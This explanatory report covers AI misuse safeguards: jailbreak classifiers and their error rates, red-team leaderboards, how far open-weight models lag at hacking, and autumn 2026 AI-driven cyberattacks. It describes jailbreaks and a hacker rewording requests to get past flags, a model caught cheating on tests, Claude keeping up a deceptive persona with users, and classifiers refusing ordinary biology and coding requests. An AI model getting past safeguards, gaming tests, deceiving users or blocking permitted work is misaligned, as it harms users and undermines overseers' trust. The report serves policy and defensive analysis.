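Before restoring the withdrawn Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the suspected jailbreak in over 99% of cases. US government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. For Fable 5.1, released at the end of August, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the top level on its scale, which leaves open whether there are jailbreaks at lower levels.

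The best independent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. In July, the researchers tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques on four companies' flagship models. An expert chose 500 combinations and a computer picked the other 1,000 at random. The researchers called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five fields.

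| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The true counts may be higher, because the automatic grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks when the researchers checked it against human judgement. Grok 4.5 did better than the previous Grok model only in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to none. In the other four fields it did no better and sometimes did worse.

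The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not mean that those models are secure, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, including the automated technique that had defeated Anthropic's classifiers earlier in the year. They describe their test as a minimum standard that developers could meet with defences others have already published and deployed.

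In September, OpenAI reported a further gain on its own set of hacking jailbreaks, with GPT-6 Astra refusing 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training of the model itself, and it runs separate classifiers as another layer. The 41% of requests that GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse is compatible with FAR.AI's zero for the same model, since a classifier may still stop a request that the model would answer.

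### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a million requests reach a model and 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones will stop 99 of the 100. It will also block about 1,000 innocent requests, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Few tests of any kind are this accurate, but most of the blocks are still wrong because innocent requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

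The same arithmetic limits real classifiers. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of requests blocks 500 per million. If 100 of those million requests are harmful, at most a fifth of the blocks can be correct. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, a million sessions would produce 50,000 interventions, and if 100 of the sessions were harmful, at most 0.2% of the interventions would be justified. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number of harmful sessions.

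The Misuse-Use Tradeoff implies that even a classifier whose flags are usually wrong may be worth using. This classifier is worth using if a harmful answer does more than about ten times as much damage as an answer to an honest user does good, which is more plausible for nerve agents than for spam. Fable's users also lose less than a whole answer, because a weaker model replies instead. But a developer that banned people on a single flag would close about ten honest accounts for every misuser's account, so bans need more evidence than blocks do.

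Information about the user can make a classifier's blocks more likely to be correct. Suppose a developer applies the same classifier only to accounts that already look suspicious, and 100 of their 10,000 requests are harmful. The classifier still catches 99 of these but now wrongly blocks only about ten harmless requests, so around 91% of its blocks are correct. OpenAI uses the same principle with Astra, which refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Identity checks and account histories can therefore make a classifier more useful even when they don't keep anyone out.

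Fable 5's launch showed how much strict classifiers can frustrate users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a model-testing company. In tests by Artificial Analysis, another testing company, about 8% of Fable's tasks went to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Silicon Canals, the safeguards also blocked questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a Gates Foundation institute, found that Fable switched to the weaker model at the start of nearly every coding session. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that he had typed only "hello!" in one of those sessions.

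Anthropic expected complaints when it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It did so because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often in its tests. Better engineering could therefore fix most of the excess blocking within two months.

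### Where no threshold works

Better engineering cannot help a classifier separate hostile requests from honest ones that read the same. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher ask for the same thing in the same words, the classifier gives both requests the same score. Across a group of such matching requests, a threshold that blocks 80% of the hostile ones also blocks 80% of the honest ones. Moving the threshold changes both percentages equally, so the classifier is no more accurate than blocking requests from that group at random.

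Medicine has many examples of useful research that could also help someone do harm. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked work on potent venoms would have blocked that research, and one that allowed such work would also have helped someone looking for a poison.

Anthropic divides computer security requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It blocks requests for ransomware and tries to allow secure coding. Breaking into a system to test its defences falls into the high-risk group, and is a crime unless the system's owner agreed to it. A user can claim to have this permission but cannot prove it in the text of a request. Fable's classifiers therefore block the whole high-risk group. As a safety margin, they also block many low-risk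 requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow.

A classifier can work much like a halt within one field. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because the classifiers caught the requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. A hacker who couldn't evade the classifiers therefore gained almost nothing from the more capable model, which is what a substitute for a halt has to achieve. Defenders also gained nothing new in the blocked areas, but everyone gained outside them, which is the advantage over a real halt. The protection weakens whenever Anthropic upgrades the fallback model. By August, blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead.

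Honest and hostile requests can read alike, so Anthropic considers frontier biology safe to offer only to trusted users, whose identity and institution provide information that the text lacks. Researchers who are refused object that the restrictions stop ordinary science, and the blocked questions about vaccines and cancer support that objection. The August update addressed part of it, but Fable still refuses requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, whose members get less restrictive safeguards for biology.

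Vetting does not entirely solve the problem either. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could answer questions about their intentions honestly and still pass. A trusted access programme has to assess the institution as well as the applicant, and keep enough records to detect changes in the work.

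### What the tests leave out

Real attackers can spend more time than the testers did. Let p be the chance that a single attempt reveals a high-risk flaw. If every attempt is equally likely to work, the chance of finding one within n attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts against the best design in the bounty tests. At that rate, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding one, and someone who makes 100,000 has about a 40% chance. Attackers learn from their failures, so their chances probably improve faster than this. Once one person finds a jailbreak, others can use it until the developer notices it and repairs the classifier.

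In other respects, the tests favour attackers more than real life does. The bounty hunters sent more than 100 queries an hour on average without being banned. A criminal who did this would risk repeated bans, though the distillation campaigns show that a well-funded group can replace thousands of accounts. Sharma and colleagues also told participants which answers had passed, whereas a novice would have no expert to check the answers.

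Most tests pose the dangerous question in full. In practice, people divide a project into pieces that look harmless, as the rocket builders in Yemen did. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. To detect such projects, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations, and Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days partly for the same reason. No published bounty programme has measured how well either approach works against a project spread over several weeks or across two companies' models.

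Some harm is not visible in any single exchange. The Chinese dating-app studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the customers thought they were paying to talk to a person. In a few cases Claude's private reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

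Fable's hacking classifiers also do not cover fraud of this kind, social engineering without malicious software, or the theft of cryptocurrency. Anthropic says separate classifiers cover some of these areas, but nearly all the tests with published hours and success rates concern weapons and hacking, so they provide almost no evidence about scams, which probably reach far more victims.

Tests of one model at a time also don't measure what happens after a refusal. In July, a user whom Fable 5 had refused could have switched to a model with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu's staff did. The user could have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58.

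## What open-weight models offer those who are shut out

Someone banned by every AI company can still download an open-weight model and run it without an account. These models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so a ban does limit the capabilities available to that person. How much depends on the lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

### How researchers measure the lag

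Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score on the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch found that the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 lagged by an average of four months.

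These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch's error range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would mean GPT-5 had matched it eight months earlier, while one at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released six weeks before. Some of the error probably moves every model's score in the same direction, which would leave the lag unchanged, but a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

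The most detailed measurement of open-weight models' hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and the hardest to someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

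The second kind of test used simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

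In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not show that the lag grew over the summer.

### Why the figures disagree

An open-weight model's measured lag behind the frontier can vary widely between tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 in general ability (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds GLM-5.2 level with the newer GPT-5.4. Estimates vary even more for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) put about eight months behind the frontier.

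| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
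| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated networks | Fell short of Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, general ability | The frontier of about August 2025 | About 8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not. Zhipu, for example, rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

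The gap also does not show up on easy tests. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8's 97.1%. On CAISI's private test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

A developer can also close the gap in one field without closing it elsewhere. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and added more training on longer and more varied tasks. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that in Zhipu's own tests, the new model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, but trailed Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. If Zhipu tested the public version of Fable 5, the CyberGym comparison favored GLM-5.3, because Fable's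 safeguards pass hacking requests to a weaker model.

AISI gave each model the same amount of text to work with, but the models differ widely in cost. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help only on tasks that the cheaper model sometimes completes, but on those tasks, comparing the models at equal cost would show a shorter lag.

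The lag varies by field even when one organisation measures it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but at about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

### What open models can already do

The danger from open models depends more on how much damage they can do than on how far they lag behind closed ones. In hacking, open models have recently reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3 is also good at building complete attacks on software without human direction. Anyone has been able to download it since the end of August.

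Vonk (2026) summarises the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts against Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none. On these two tests, then, the open model was less than five months behind Mythos Preview.

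Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has accused it of copying Claude, so it has some interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But CAISI and the security research firm Irregular also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In Irregular's tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Some of its scores may be too high, because Irregular also caught it cheating to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

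The clearest demonstration involved Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch study of the time between Mozilla publishing a Firefox security fix and users receiving it. The study used GLM-5.3 to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and every attack succeeded. Each would have stolen a file from a user's computer if the user just opened the attacker's web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days, and the fastest took 12 hours.

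The $1,000 excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment, or about $17,000 for each version. A criminal gang would also have to do some of that preparation, though it could reuse the results against later versions. The researchers spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome. All of these failed, but the researchers caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. They reported one flaw that their latest attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

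In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. That result isn't directly comparable with Epoch's, because Epoch counted browser versions and an attacker needs only one usable flaw in each version. Still, an ability that Anthropic demonstrated with a restricted model in June was available to anyone by the end of August.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Benchmark scores also don't show whether a model would help someone get further in a laboratory.

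Anthropic's classifiers block much of what Fable could say about virology, so an open model several months behind closed ones could already give a would-be misuser more help with dangerous biology than Fable does. If so, a misuser who could not get past the classifiers would lose little when Anthropic closed their account.

### What open models refuse

SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, which looked like ordinary security work because they did not state a malicious purpose. A misuser who also left out the malicious purpose would presumably get the same compliance that SaferAI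 did.

Other open models are no stricter. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. The safeguards on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks, according to the UK AISI / CAISI assessment.

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Anthropic's researchers still got past the finished safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards.

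Better refusals would not have helped for long, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once after discovering it, but Zhipu can't alter or recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could ban customers and filter requests much as Anthropic does. At present, hosts seem to offer little protection. The Epoch researchers encountered no refusals or safeguards from any provider, including Zhipu, while they attacked Firefox. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say a real attacker's activity would otherwise have looked the same.

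### Removing the knowledge before release

Access controls do not apply to a downloaded copy of a model. However, a developer can create gaps in the model's knowledge by removing dangerous material from the training data, and a downloaded copy will have the same gaps.

This is likely to leave only a small gap in hacking ability. A model that learns to write and debug software well probably acquires much of what hacking requires, even if its training data included little about attacks.

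Removal may work better in biology, where a misuser needs specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of small models (6.9 billion parameters). They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore protect less against a misuser who already had the right papers.

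Hacking ability may not stay out of a model in the same way. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu's further training raised the score on Anthropic's harder test from zero to nearly the level of Mythos Preview. Most criminals could not afford a training programme like Zhipu's, but another laboratory could, and if it published the resulting model, everyone would have access to the missing skill.

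Removing training data also affects every user equally, so a hospital testing its own defences gets the same weakened model as the gang attacking it, and verifying the hospital's identity cannot restore what the model never learned. The modular training that Roland and colleagues propose would be more flexible, because a developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the full version only to vetted users on its own servers. Either method protects the public only if all the leading open developers adopt it, since a misuser needs just one capable model released without it.

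### Whether bans buy only months

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague, unskilled prompts. The hacker said he had permission to test the systems. The two models flagged a total of ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past every one by rewording his requests. Uren believes the same man could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. He wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their systems, on the assumption that everyone will soon have their own Mythos-level model.

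GLM-5.3 appeared two months later and supports Uren's forecast, at least for building exploits. His main example is less helpful because the hacker used only closed models. It shows that the safeguards on those models were weak, but there is only Uren's judgement on whether Qwen would have done as well. Uren also says that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns and that expert users benefited most.

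Calling access restrictions "moot" also undervalues a delay of a few months. Before open models caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That temporary head start is useful if the software's owners fix the flaws.

A banned hacker who turns to an open model that is four to seven months behind loses four to seven months of progress, but some months bring far more progress than others. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A hacker who lost access to GPT-5.5 in May therefore lost much more than one who lost access to the best closed model in March, even if open models were the same number of months behind.

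Limited hardware can put users further behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 Flash, a version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming graphics card has. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year or less, so someone who uses only an ordinary home computer may be up to a year behind.

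Most people can avoid that by renting hardware or paying a host, but then another company may keep records of what they do. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that fear of such records had helped keep attackers away from closed models, because an investigator could later read their methods and targets. A cautious criminal may prefer to run a weaker model at home for the same reason, in which case a ban from Claude takes away a service they were already reluctant to use.

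Open models are further behind on long operations. In the joint UK and US tests, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. A spy agency that wants an AI agent to work through a large network by itself would therefore lose more from a ban than someone who needs a single exploit.

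Repeated, inexpensive attempts can make up for some of this. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten would cost under $500 if they cost as much as AISI's attempts with GLM-5.2. However, the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-guarded company, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, making the remaining nine much less likely to work.

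If only the closed laboratories halted training, open developers would eventually catch up with the last closed models. Existing figures suggest this would take months rather than years, but they come from a period when closed models kept improving and open developers could copy from them. Zhipu was collecting answers from Opus 4.6 and another American model not long before it released GLM-5.3, and it is unclear how much of GLM-5.3's improvement came from those answers.

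The earlier calculation assumed that open developers would slow down with less to copy. Chinese laboratories would also have limited computing power to advance on their own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by two months, which shows how much a developer can gain by further training a model it already has. A halt at the closed laboratories might even speed up open development if their researchers and customers moved to companies that were still training.

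Open developers could also keep copying closed models during the halt, because those models would still be on sale. The more these developers depend on copying, the more closed laboratories would need to protect their existing models from distillation to keep open models from catching up.

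## How much harm has got through

Incident records show how people have used AI models, whereas benchmarks and staged attacks only measure what people could do with them. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks that AI agents largely carry out themselves. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise sharply since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost mainly to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models and illegal resellers both let attackers get around developers' bans.

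### Attacks in autumn 2026

The NCSC calls the software agentic offensive frameworks. Security specialists built these programs to test defences with the owner's permission. The user connects a model and describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents look for weaknesses, break in and copy data with little further direction. The best known is Artex, which a Chinese engineer published in July 2026. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), Artex has been used maliciously since at least August. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

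An FBI alert links Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks, to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took personal data on about 67,000 people. In another campaign, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The FBI does not say how many attempts worked. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. Google found a different framework, Cairn, in a campaign against aerospace organisations, according to Geller (2026) in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*.

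The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. It was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other personnel systems for more than ten days, partly because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

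Japan has the most useful numbers, because companies there must report personal data breaches within three to five days of discovering them. The daily averages below are calculated from figures in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
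| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Companies filed 1,264 reports between April and September, slightly more than in the whole of the previous year. The rate of filing then rose fivefold within weeks.

These figures do not show how many of the attacks involved AI. Nippon.com says only that AI tools are thought to be behind many of them. One break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, and news about Artex may have led companies to look for and find older intrusions. But even if these two effects accounted for half of October's reports, the rest would be about 26 a day, more than double September's rate. The count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so it would miss attacks like those on South Korea's financial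 institutions.

People can easily blame AI for harm it may not have caused. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's alert, Microsoft 365 failed, American aviation authorities grounded flights nationwide for hours, and customers of large US banks had trouble with their accounts. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged linking the outages to Artex.

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to AI attack frameworks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the notice does not name victims or give a number of incidents. There is good evidence that attacks have increased, but nobody can yet say how large the increase is outside Japan.

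### Why officials saw no rise at first

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual report, experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws that companies were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise that had begun in September.

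This is partly because the attacks were new and started far from Britain. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that in September the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Marchive's *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (2026) says that agentic attacks appeared in Asia that month and then spread. A British official looking at British incidents in September would have seen little sign of them.

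The early November statement also used a different measure, comparing attacks with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. But the autumn's attackers mostly used familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, either of which might once have gone unnoticed for years. Attacks on such weaknesses can multiply even if hackers exploit new flaws no more than before.

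Delay probably explains the rest. A victim has to notice the intrusion and report it, and investigators have to work out what the attacker used. The Commission took four weeks to publicly confirm its own case.

A rule that halted development once serious misuse appeared in official records would be subject to the same delay. Four months passed between the publication of Artex and the NCSC's announcement. By the AI Security Institute's shorter estimate, open-weight models take about that long to match the best closed models at hacking. By the time the records justified a halt, attackers might already be able to download models equivalent to the best ones that existed when the misuse began.

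### Which models attackers use

Artex has no AI model of its own and can work with Claude, GPT or Chinese models, so the user's choice of model is some evidence about the access controls. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on Artex systems controlled by attackers, with DeepSeek's Flash family used far more than the others. It attributes this choice to the models' good balance of capabilities, low price, and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing.

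The security company ReliaQuest had described a similar preference in June, before Artex appeared. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of ReliaQuest's study, reports that the safeguards on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok interrupt attacks partway through and that criminals cannot reliably get around them. Criminals therefore turn to open models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which are less capable but more predictable. These models run on the criminal's own machine, so no provider can cut off the session.

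ReliaQuest sells defences against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in its report's conclusion that organisations with AI-based defences have the advantage. Its finding about safeguards is easier to believe, because developers' own records contain similar cases, such as Zhipu giving up on copying Fable's hacking skills. But the same records also describe a Russian espionage group that used the older Claude models at every stage of its work, so "cannot reliably" is too strong for those models.

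Greig reports Amazon's finding that several groups with links to China used Artex to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. The groups used stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, so their victims paid for it. A separate campaign used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. AI developers that ask for a selfie could face the same technique.

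The share of attacks that use guarded, resold or open models is unknown on this evidence. Neither the FBI nor the NCSC gives percentages, and ReliaQuest's study, as Antipov summarises it, ranks criminals' preferences without counting attacks. Measuring the shares would be difficult because a victim's logs record what the attacker did but usually not which model the attacker used. The FBI's information comes from systems that attackers controlled and Anthropic's comes from Claude accounts, so each sees mostly one kind of attacker.

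The missing figure makes it hard to estimate how many attacks bans prevent. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 60 of every 100 attacks use open models and 40 use closed ones, through resold, stolen or ordinary accounts. If developers blocked all 40 and the attackers moved three quarters of them to open models, the bans would prevent 10 attacks. If 80 of the 100 used closed models instead, the same bans would prevent 20.

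Attackers' preference for DeepSeek is ambiguous evidence about whether access controls work. If hackers use a weaker model because Claude refuses them, the controls have reduced how much AI helps them, even though the attacks still happen. But a criminal who wants to scan thousands of companies might choose the cheapest adequate model even if no developer had safeguards. The FBI mentions both price and safeguards in its alert but doesn't separate their effects.

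Access controls could also reach further. Artex connects to outside model providers, so some attackers probably use DeepSeek models through a hosting company instead of running their own copies. Stricter checks by hosts would force those attackers to run the models on their own hardware or find a less strict host.

If the closed laboratories had halted development in July, these attackers would still have had the same software and, as far as the FBI's evidence shows, the same models. The frameworks probably contributed more to the change between spring and autumn than any new frontier model did, although stronger open-weight models also appeared over the summer. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* had predicted this pattern.

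Removing Artex from the code-sharing site GitHub did not stop it from spreading either. Its developer took it down on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belong to researchers, and the publicity may have attracted users, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

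### The case for better defences

The NCSC says that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following good security practice. If so, the best response may be neither bans nor a halt. A ban affects one customer of one company, and a halt affects only models that do not exist yet. Closing an exposed system protects it from every attacker, whichever model they use, without requiring honest AI users to prove their identity or accept refusals.

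The agency also says the attack frameworks are easy to detect because they make many attempts in a short time. Some attackers have not removed the tool's name, so the FBI tells defenders to look for "artex" in their network traffic. The NCSC expects that detection may become harder if future frameworks are built for stealth.

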